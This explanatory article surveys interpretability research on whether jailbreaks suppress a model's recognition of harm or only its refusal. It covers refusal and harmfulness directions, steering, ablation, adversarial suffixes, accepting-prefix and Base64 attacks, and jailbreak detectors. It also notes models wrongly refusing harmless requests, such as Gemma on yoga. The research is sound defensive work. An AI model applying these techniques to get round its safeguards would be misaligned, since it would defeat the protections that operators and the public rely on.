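# Harm recognition suppression versus refusal suppression as explanations of how jailbreaks work

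## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before releasing a model as a chat assistant, a company trains it to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with crime, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is a change to the input, or to the start of the answer, that makes the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

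*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to say which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the prompt also told it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of acceptance. The question was in plain English both times, so the difference must lie in how the model processed it. Researchers have proposed two explanations for that difference.

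Under harm recognition suppression, the jailbreak weakens or reverses the model's internal signal of harm. The model then represents the stop-sign question much like a question about pruning a hedge, so nothing triggers a refusal. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes a strong form of this view, concluding that jailbreak prompts distort the model's internal representation of harmfulness so that it classifies malicious instructions as safe. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) is more cautious. It reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably lower the harmfulness measured inside most of the models it studied, but its 2024 version describes the evidence as correlational and allows that other mechanisms may be at work.

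Under refusal suppression, the harm signal survives, and the jailbreak blocks or outweighs only the refusal. The model registers the stop-sign question as harmful but answers it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that certain jailbreaks work this way. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, use "safety relay" for the link through which recognised harm normally leads to refusal. Under refusal suppression, this relay fails. "Refusal suppression" is also the name Wei and colleagues gave to a kind of jailbreak prompt that forbids the usual phrases of refusal, and Ball and colleagues list that attack under the same name. Whether such a prompt works by refusal suppression in the sense used here has to be tested by experiment.

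If the harm signal survives a jailbreak, a developer can build a monitor that reads it, but if the jailbreak erases the signal, the monitor fails along with the refusal.

### Reading and editing hidden states

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called its hidden state, which typically consists of thousands of numbers. The residual stream carries these vectors from layer to layer. Each layer updates them by adding the outputs of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

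A chat template wraps the user's message in special tokens that mark where the user stops and the assistant begins. The last instruction token (t_inst) ends the user's message, and the post-instruction tokens (t_post-inst) come between the message and the answer. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request, but Zhao and colleagues found that its hidden states encode mainly harmfulness at t_inst and mainly refusal at t_post-inst.

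The standard way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden state at a fixed layer and position, averages within each set, and subtracts:

r = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests)

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give the vectors (4, 5) and (6, 3), with average (5, 4). Two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with average (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A hidden state's score is its projection onto r̂. The first harmful request scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 and the second 6.6, while the harmless requests score 1.2 and 1.6. The midpoint between the two groups' average scores is 3.9, which can serve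 as the boundary.

A jailbreak could rewrite the prompt around the request that scored 6.6. If this moves the hidden state from (6, 3) to (5, 1), the score drops to 4.6, so the harm signal is weaker but the request still lies on the harmful side. If the hidden state moves to (2, 2) instead, the score drops to 2.8, which puts the request on the harmless side.

A probe reads a model's hidden state using a boundary learned from examples. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) uses a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token, trained on plain harmful and benign prompts. On four small open models, it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the hidden state contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses. A poorly designed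 probe may also be tracking violent vocabulary rather than harm.

To find out what a direction causes, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In the toy example, adding r to the harmless request at (2, 0) moves it to (6, 3), where a harmful request sat. If the model then refuses, the direction can cause refusal and does not merely accompany it. Because any large enough change can disturb a model, Ball and colleagues also steered with a random vector of the same length as a control.

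Ablation removes a direction altogether, by subtracting from each hidden state x its own component along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The harmful request at (6, 3) becomes (0.72, −0.96), which scores zero. Every other request also scores zero after the same treatment, so harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along the direction.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied these tools to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), and most later work starts from their definition. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and every post-instruction token, which gave many candidate directions per model. They then tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added,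 with little other change in behaviour.

The selected direction worked in all 13 open chat models tested, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating it at all layers and token positions largely stopped refusals in models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Adding it at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

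The yoga answer is consistent with both explanations. Adding the direction might trigger refusal directly, with the model then supplying a reason, or it might make the model treat yoga as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues named the direction after its effect, but they built it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and models ordinarily refuse the harmful ones. They acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger". Their finding that an adversarial suffix (an optimised string appended to the request) suppresses the direction in one small model therefore does not by itself favour either explanation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average over prompts the model did not refuse from the average over prompts it refused. This isolates refusal better, although the two groups still differ in harmfulness to the extent that the model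 refuses harmful requests.

Later work has also weakened the claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controls refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the ablation and found that it greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 68% to 20%, but did not eliminate them. Wollschläger and colleagues challenge the claim directly. According to *Minionese* (2026), they found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct, but that steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. "The refusal direction" is therefore best understood as one effective way to control refusal. A low reading along it is evidence that the refusal signal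 is weak, but does not prove that the signal is absent.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two explanations are easy to confuse with an older pair of ideas from Wei and colleagues, who traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. One of these, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against safety. The instruction to open with a cheerful acceptance does this, because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the accepting phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer complied.

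Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The model had learned Base64 from general training data, but its safety training probably contained nothing like it. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, and both ideas are still used to classify jailbreaks.

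Wei and colleagues use competing objectives and mismatched generalisation to explain what in training leaves a model open to attack. They had only black-box access, meaning that they saw prompts and answers but no hidden states. Refusal suppression and harm recognition suppression are explanations of what happens inside the model during an attack, so they do not correspond to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation respectively.

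*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies harmful requests presented as educational under competing objectives, because the framing stimulates the goal of being helpful. But the framing could just as well make the request look less harmful, which would be harm recognition suppression. Ball and colleagues took most of their 26 attack types from Wei and colleagues, including several competing-objectives attacks, and still found a lower harm signal for most of the attacks that worked. Encoded text is also ambiguous. The model may never form a harm signal for a Base64 string, or it may form one but not refuse because safety training never tied harm in that format to refusal. Either would count as mismatched generalisation.

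### Predictions

The two explanations compete only if harm and refusal are separate signals in the model. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption as a hypothesis. It proposes a recognition axis ("Knowing") and an execution axis ("Acting"), and predicts that editing one will not activate the other. If the signals can vary independently, a request can fall into any of four states: both signals present, harm only, refusal only, or neither.

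| | Refusal signal present | Refusal signal absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm signal present** | A plain harmful request, which the model refuses | A jailbreak that works by refusal suppression |
| **Harm signal absent** | A harmless request that the model refuses by mistake | An ordinary harmless request, or a jailbreak that works by harm recognition suppression |

The top-left cell also includes the possibility that both signals stay at full strength during a jailbreak but a compliance signal, internal activity that pushes the model towards answering, outweighs them. This is refusal suppression in the broad sense, since harm recognition survives and only the refusal is prevented. It has its own column below because the refusal signal would measure differently than if the jailbreak had weakened it. The table shows what each pure case predicts for a successful jailbreak.

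| Test | Harm recognition suppression | Refusal suppression, with a weakened refusal signal | Compliance signal outweighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probe at t_inst | Score falls, and crosses the boundary if the signal reverses | Score stays near that of the plain request | Score stays near that of the plain request |
| Reading along the refusal direction at t_post-inst | Low | Low | Near its usual level |
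| Steering: restore the harm signal to its usual level | Refusal returns | Little change, as nothing was missing | Little change |
| Steering: restore the refusal signal to its usual level | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Asking the model whether the request is harmful | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Restoring the refusal signal brings refusal back under both of the main explanations, so that result does little to show which is right. Restoring the harm signal is a more informative test, as long as the signal is raised only to its usual level. Raising it further might force a refusal in any of the three cases.

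Measurements will often fall between the columns, especially when a jailbreak reduces the harm signal without reversing it, as with the toy request that dropped from 6.6 to 4.6. A probe would still classify that request as harmful, which fits refusal suppression. But if refusal needs a score of at least 5, the jailbreak worked entirely because of the drop, and harm recognition suppression is the better description. Two versions of the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* differ on this point. In the July 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce refusal signals "without reversing" the model's internal belief of harmfulness. The conference version has "without suppressing", which is a stronger claim because it also rules out a reduction.

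The model's own answer about whether a request is harmful can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and have the model reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Because a verdict of harm requires an accepting word, a tendency to refuse cannot be mistaken for recognition of harm. However, that tendency can still make the model label a harmful request harmless. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a question while amplifying attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) that support safe behaviour. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a fivefold amplification cut the share of harmful requests identified as harmful from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model still recognised the harm, but its stronger tendency to refuse produced the refusing word, which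 in this task means "harmless".

### The case for a compliance signal

Deng and colleagues also give a concrete example of how a compliance signal could work. They studied an attack that takes a cue to continue the text and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it. They classed attention heads as safety heads if switching them off made the attack succeed more often, and as continuation heads if switching them off made it succeed less often. In Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered the figure to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The two kinds of head seem to push in opposite directions, which suggests a test that the other accounts do not. The test would weaken the push towards compliance, leave the harm and refusal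 signals alone, and check whether the refusal comes back.

Other work reaches similar conclusions by different methods. Kwon describes harm as "overpowered" rather than ignored when an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, but doesn't claim that anything actively suppresses the refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds a partial compliance signal in the written reasoning of models that reason before they answer. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extract a "toxic concept" from the difference between harmful and benign prompts, and a "jailbreak concept" from the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. They find that both harmful and jailbreak prompts activate the toxic concept, and argue that the jailbreak concept overrides it. When they map the jailbreak concept to vocabulary, the top-ranked words include "sure" and "yes", as expected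 if the concept pushes the model towards compliance.

However, their subtraction captures every difference between a jailbreak prompt and a plain harmful one, including any push towards compliance the jailbreak added and any harm or refusal signal it removed. A vector that seems to promote compliance may therefore work partly by reducing refusal. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to measure harm and refusal separately, using a direction for each that isn't just a proxy for the other.

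## Do language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately?

Zhao and colleagues looked for such a pair of directions in July 2025. They had noticed that chat models refuse the same harmful requests far less often when the post-instruction tokens are missing from the prompt. Those tokens contain no information about what the user wants, so their absence shouldn't make a request look less harmful. They inferred that models form the refusal, at least in some cases, while processing the post-instruction tokens. They therefore compared hidden states at t_inst with those at the last token of the prompt, which they use as t_post-inst.

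### Four groups of requests

If a model represents refused harmful requests differently from accepted harmless ones, the difference could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues also included harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak.

The two groups that the model had handled correctly served as reference clusters. For each mistake, the researchers asked which cluster its hidden state h lay closer to. One of their measures is a difference of cosines:

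s = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive s means the request is grouped with the harmful requests that the model refused. If a position encodes harm, s should be positive for a harmful request even when the model answers it, and negative for a harmless request even when the model refuses it. If the position encodes refusal, s should be negative for the answered harmful request and positive for the refused harmless one.

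At t_inst, the end of the user's message, the scores tracked whether a request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered tended to score like the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused tended to score like the harmless ones it answered. At t_post-inst, a few tokens later, the scores instead tracked whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it answered tended to score like harmless ones it answered.

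The wrongly refused requests are also some evidence that the hidden state at t_inst reflects more than vocabulary. Models often refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. If alarming words alone determined that hidden state, these requests should have landed in the harmful cluster.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at every post-instruction token and at the three tokens before them. t_inst was the only position where, in every model, both kinds of mistake fell on the side that their harmfulness predicts. A reading taken one token too early or too late may therefore not measure harm at all. Readings at t_inst may also be confounded, because t_inst is whatever token ends the user's message. If harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a difference of means at t_inst could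 reflect the punctuation. Matching the final tokens across the groups would rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues raise a second interpretation of the result at t_post-inst. That position may also encode harmfulness, and the model may have misclassified the requests it mishandles. It would then answer a harmful request because, by the end of the prompt, it represented the request as harmless. Clustering cannot rule this out, because such a request would look the same as one the model classified correctly but failed to refuse. Distinguishing the two requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect.

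### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at t_inst as the harmfulness direction, and extracted the refusal direction at t_post-inst. In Llama 2, they report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. The cosine is small but probably not zero. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts the cosine expected between two unrelated directions at 0.012 in OLMo-3-7B, a similarly sized model from the research institute Ai2. A stricter baseline, which allows for the uneven spread of real hidden states, goes up to about 0.07.

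Steering harmless requests along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them. At first sight this suggests that the two directions are the same thing after all. But adding a vector of length α along one direction changes the score along the other by only

α × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.1, a push of 10 along the harmfulness direction moves the refusal score by 1. The harmfulness direction is therefore unlikely to cause refusals just by overlapping with the refusal direction. More plausibly, the later layers process the steered request as they would process any harmful one, and the usual link from harm to refusal does the rest. Smoke under a detector and a finger on the alarm button both ring the bell, by different routes.

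The low cosine is weaker evidence of separate representations than it looks, though, because the two directions come from different tokens, and a model might well represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens. In *HARC*, a paper on training models to tie the two signals together, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token at which they read the hidden states. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, also find the two directions only weakly aligned in three models, but they too compare different tokens, and they use a stand-in for the refusal direction.

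For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction further downstream. When both directions came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this second figure was nearly guaranteed, because the sets of prompts that defined the two directions overlapped. Since the cosine for the same model can be 0.16 or 0.977 depending on where and how the researcher builds the directions, it is not enough on its own to establish whether the model has one concept or two.

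### The reply inversion task

A better test needs a situation in which harm and refusal call for different words. In ordinary chat they call for the same ones, since the model meets a harmful request with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' appended question about harm, which they call the reply inversion task, breaks this connection, because "Certainly" now means harmful and "No" means harmless. (One sentence of the authors' web summary has this the wrong way round, as a reader of the post noticed.)

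Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if the direction represents harmfulness, but leave it at "No" if the direction is only another way of triggering refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their results with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
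|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (a cake) | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Harmful (a bomb) | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The "Certainly" about the cake is the most informative result, because a direction that only promoted refusal would not be expected to produce an accepting word. The direction cannot be one that promotes agreement in general either, because it makes models refuse harmless requests in ordinary chat. A change in how the model represents harm explains both effects. Subtracting the direction has the reverse effect, making the model label the harmful request in the bomb example harmless.

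Reblitz-Richardson ran the test independently and got a mixed result. Adding a harm direction switched 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. It switched 23% in Llama-3.1-8B at first, but none in a stricter version that set the steering vector to a matched length and used a random direction as a control. In that version, the harm direction pushed answers slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The best evidence for a separate harmfulness direction has thus not replicated cleanly in one of the most studied open models, though this doesn't refute what Zhao and colleagues found in their own models.

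### Does the refusal direction simply promote the word "No"?

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. It left the model's answer about a harmless request at "No", which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that the model's judgement of the request had not changed. But it also turned the answer about the bomb into "No", and it would be odd to conclude that the model now represented bomb-making as harmless. If the direction produces "No" whatever the request, the "No" about the cake is weak evidence of the model's judgement. The direction might have made the model represent the cake request as somewhat harmful, while a stronger push towards refusing words hid the change. The same kind of interference seems to have occurred when Deng and colleagues amplified safety heads, which made Qwen2.5-7B label most harmful requests harmless.

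A commenter called jamies raised this point on the authors' LessWrong post about the work, asking whether the "refusal rate" plotted for the reply inversion task was really just the rate of "No" answers. If so, jamies argued, the direction had failed to produce a refusal, because a model that answers "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer it. In jamies's view, this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all, though not the main purpose of the experiment.

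The first author, Jiachen Zhao, confirmed that the refusal rate in this task is the "No" rate. Zhao explained that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to lead the model to produce words that express refusal. Those words vary with context. Zhao called this effect more "shallow" than the true refusal jamies had in mind, and considered it an open question whether models have a concept of declining to answer, beyond a habit of using certain words.

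In a follow-up, jamies asked what would happen if the model were not forced to choose between "No" and "Certainly". Zhao replied that the outputs would probably be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes still answering something like "No". Zhao offered this as an expectation rather than an experimental result.

The refusal direction may well promote "No", as the paper more or less accepts, but the experiment is still evidence that this direction isn't the model's harm signal. If it were, adding it to the cake request should have produced "Certainly", and it didn't. A representation of harm shouldn't promote refusing words where those words mean "harmless". The experiment doesn't prove the stronger claim that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Neutral labels would help to test that claim. The model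 could answer A for harmful and B for harmless, with the letters swapped in half of the trials, so that neither answer is a refusing word.

The same reasoning applies to the yoga refusal reported by Arditi and colleagues. The refusal direction makes refusal words more likely even when the task gives them a different meaning, so Gemma's statement that yoga could be dangerous was more likely a justification generated to fit the refusal than a sign that the model had come to represent yoga as harmful. This is an inference, because nobody ran the reply inversion task on that example.

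### Different categories and different origins

Zhao and colleagues also computed the directions separately for different categories of risk. Harmfulness directions varied more across categories than refusal directions did. This fits the idea of two signals. A model needs to distinguish fraud from weapons for many purposes besides safety, but it can refuse both kinds of request in much the same words. If a single signal did both jobs, the two sets of directions should vary by about the same amount.

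The contrast is a matter of degree, since the refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also differed between categories. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory post about Olmo 3 7B, reports that the directions for subcategories of harm share a structured space but do not converge on a single direction.

A harmfulness direction averaged over many categories of harm underestimates harmfulness in categories whose own directions differ from the average. If the direction for some kind of fraud lies at 60 degrees to the average, the score captures only half of its strength, because cos 60° = 0.5. A jailbreak study that uses mostly such requests could report a weak harm signal that was already weak without the jailbreak. Comparing each jailbreak prompt with the plain version of the same request avoids this problem.

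Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two sets of directions might also help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further (fine-tuned) on unsafe content in one area starts to misbehave in others. Fine-tuning may act on the refusal signal that all areas share without affecting the more specific harm signals. They do not test this explanation.

Models also seem to develop representations of harm and refusal at different stages of training. Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of OLMo-3, so Reblitz-Richardson could track its representations through training. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, which has had no chat or safety training. Directions for moral content were already almost fully formed when pretraining ended, and later training rotated them once, by about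 40 degrees, and then left them in place. Reblitz-Richardson finds that most of the harm direction lies outside these moral directions, so the same pattern may not hold for harm. But *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* suggests that the model also starts to represent harm during pretraining. Harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect when used to steer the finished chat model, although directions from later stages steered it much more effectively.

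Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the models' internal harmfulness signal. According to their project page, the refusal signal barely changed either. If that is right, a compliance signal would explain the models' behaviour better than a missing refusal signal.

### How the separation depends on depth

Whether harm and refusal look separate also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed both directions at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most similar around layer 12, became less similar through the late layers, and were nearly orthogonal at layer 27. A prompt can therefore raise one score without the other at layer 27, but at layer 12 a prompt that raises one will tend to raise the other. A researcher who measured only layer 12 could easily conclude that the model has a single safety signal.

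In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a modest bump between layers 13 and 19 and a sharp rise at layer 28, the last layer. The signals therefore start out entangled in the middle layers and separate later in Llama, but not in Qwen. The caveat about tokens applies to both models, since each cosine compares a direction from t_inst with one from t_post-inst.

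Chua and colleagues added Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-3 14B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and describe the structure as replicating across all five model families. They worked with four directions per model: harmfulness and refusal in the prompt, and another pair computed from the first 32 tokens of the answer. In all five families, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the answer were distinct from each other, and each prompt direction resembled its counterpart in the answer. But the separation within the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues had claimed, varied between families. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma, while the two directions were more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

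The comparison of the five families also used one selected layer per model, and the selection favoured separation. Chua and colleagues scored each layer by the formula

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in answer)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in answer)|

A layer gets a high score only if harm and refusal are distinct in both the prompt and the answer, and each concept keeps its direction from one to the other. The score was meant for choosing where to intervene, and it is sensible for that purpose. It is weaker as evidence of replication, because the search selects the layers closest to the expected pattern. Even so, the fit is sometimes loose. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, the harm and refusal directions in the answer had a cosine of 0.69, and Chua and colleagues describe them as closer to a single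 axis.

### How closely harm and refusal are linked

Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal matter for jailbreaks mainly if one can change without the other. Wu and colleagues steered models to read ambiguous prompts as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9.5% of the prompts it read that way, so increasing recognition does not always increase refusal. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, however, refused more than 93% of theirs.

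Reblitz-Richardson measured the connection from the other side, by asking what information the refusal depends on. The method, interchange patching, takes two matched requests that a model judges differently and copies part of the hidden state from one to the other. A full copy shifts the refusal reading by some amount. Copying only a chosen set of directions shifts it by less, and the ratio

R = shift from the restricted copy / shift from the full copy

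shows how much of the effect those directions carry. In OLMo-3-7B, with 42 pairs of requests, the harm direction alone gave R = 0.33 for refusal. Copying 16 directions of moral content gave no more, at 0.24, although the same copy reproduced 0.66 of the shift in the model's moral judgement. Refusal in this model thus seems to draw on harm and little else of the moral content, while most of what moves it lies outside the moral directions altogether. The gap between refusal and moral judgement is uncertain, because the confidence interval that Reblitz-Richardson computed for the difference includes zero.

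Llama-3.1-8B again behaves differently. Copying its moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the shift in refusal, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone, so its refusals appear to depend on a broader range of moral content. Ablating its refusal direction also disrupted moral judgement the most, lowering accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions barely affected it. In OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. Moral judgement is related to harm recognition but is not the same thing. Still, the result suggests that an intervention aimed at refusal in Llama may affect more than refusal.

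## What is the evidence that jailbreaks leave harm recognition intact?

The first evidence that jailbroken models still recognise harm predates the discovery of the refusal direction. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues asked whether a jailbroken model complies because it mistakes the harmful request for a safe one. They studied Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and subtracted the model's hidden states within each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences, which they took as a direction for harmfulness. It separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy.

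Zou and colleagues repeated the test under two attacks. One told the model to begin with an accepting phrase, much like the stop-sign prompt, and got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time. The other added an adversarial suffix and worked in the vast majority of cases. Accuracy stayed above 90% under both attacks, so they concluded that the model must have complied for some reason other than mistaking the requests for safe ones.

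The suffix result is the stronger of the two because Vicuna refused so few of those requests. In a separate test with 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions, it refused only 16% of the harmful ones under the suffix attack. With an even split, 90% accuracy means that the direction misclassified at most 20% of the harmful instructions, which would happen if all its errors were on harmful ones. If the same rates held in both tests, Vicuna answered at least 64% of the harmful instructions even though the direction classified them as harmful.

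However, accuracy only shows which side of the boundary a request falls on. In most cases, then, jailbreaks probably don't reverse harm recognition, but they could still weaken it.

Zou and colleagues also steered the model with a conditional intervention, which pushes a hidden state further towards whichever side, harmful or harmless, it is already on. Vicuna then refused most of the harmful instructions under both attacks and still followed the benign ones. If the attacks had reversed the harm signal, the intervention should have pushed those requests further towards the harmless side, so this is causal evidence against reversal. The attacks may still have weakened the signal, since strengthening it restored refusal. But a large enough boost could also force a refusal if the signal had stayed at its usual level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attacks weakened the signal or left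 it intact.

### What adversarial suffixes do to refusal

Zou and colleagues did not measure refusal separately from harm, so they could not tell what the attacks had changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction under attack, but did not measure a separate harm signal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused, running each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction both for the unchanged instructions and for those with a random suffix. The adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

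Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This analysis covers one suffix in one small model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) optimised 10,000 suffixes per model and also found that suffixes that transfer successfully tend to push hidden states against the refusal direction, though they also push them at right angles to it.

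Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with that of *Representation Engineering*, where suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness. If models represent harm and refusal separately, refusal suppression can explain both results, since it predicts a steady harm signal and a weak refusal signal. But the results come from different models and different suffixes, and harm recognition suppression also predicts a weak refusal signal at the last token.

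The models' architecture lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a suffix that follows the request cannot alter the hidden states of the request's own tokens. Neither experiment tested this, but it means that any harm signal carried by the final word of the plain request remains unchanged when a suffix is added. The suffix can only affect whether later tokens pick up that signal, and the shift in attention suggests that some of the heads responsible for refusal stop picking it up.

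Whether harm recognition is "intact" therefore depends on which token positions a researcher examines. When a suffix is attached, t_inst is the last token of the suffix instead of the request, and the harm signal may not reach it. Unlike a suffix, rewording the request or putting text before it can change the request's own hidden states, so the harm signal isn't guaranteed to survive there.

### Belief scores on jailbreak prompts

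Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals on the same jailbreak prompts. They reused the score from their four-group experiment, which is positive when a hidden state is closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of accepted harmless ones. They call the score at t_inst the model's belief of harmfulness and the score at t_post-inst its belief of refusal.

They tested three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion (which argues that the model should help) and prompt templates. For comparison, they also scored harmful requests that the model refused. Overall, jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores, like requests the model accepts, but some still had large harmfulness scores. In those cases, the model's hidden state at the end of the user's message still resembled its state for a harmful request, and a few tokens later it resembled its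 state for a request it was about to answer.

A large harmfulness score under attack is much better evidence for refusal suppression than a merely positive one, since a positive score could still be lower than it was without the attack. The negative refusal scores do less to separate the explanations. Hidden states at t_post-inst cluster by whether the model refuses, so a successful jailbreak's hidden state should be close to those of accepted requests, whatever made the jailbreak succeed. The refusal scores are only weak evidence against the idea that the refusal signal stays at full strength while a compliance signal outweighs it. The score compares whole hidden states, so a strong push towards compliance could move a hidden state towards the accepted cluster without removing the refusal signal.

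Zhao and colleagues write only that some jailbreak methods reduce refusal "without radically suppressing" the judgement of harmfulness, and "may not reverse" it. The qualification is missing only from their conference slides, which describe the models as identifying the jailbroken prompts as harmful and deciding not to refuse them. The scores support the narrower claim. Latent Guard, a detector based on the same clusters, classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly in Qwen2, which suggests that about a quarter of them fell on the harmless side. For that quarter, harm recognition suppression looks like the better explanation.

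Chua and colleagues offer a related but weaker hypothesis. They suggest that certain jailbreaks exploit the layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge, and suppress the refusal direction there whether or not the harm signal is present.

### The "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts

The concept analysis in *JBShield*, by Zhang and colleagues, makes the broadest case that harm recognition survives jailbreaks. It covers nine attacks on five models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). The attacks include prompts that users had shared online, optimised suffixes, automatically refined templates, requests disguised as fragments or hints, and requests in Base64 or Zulu.

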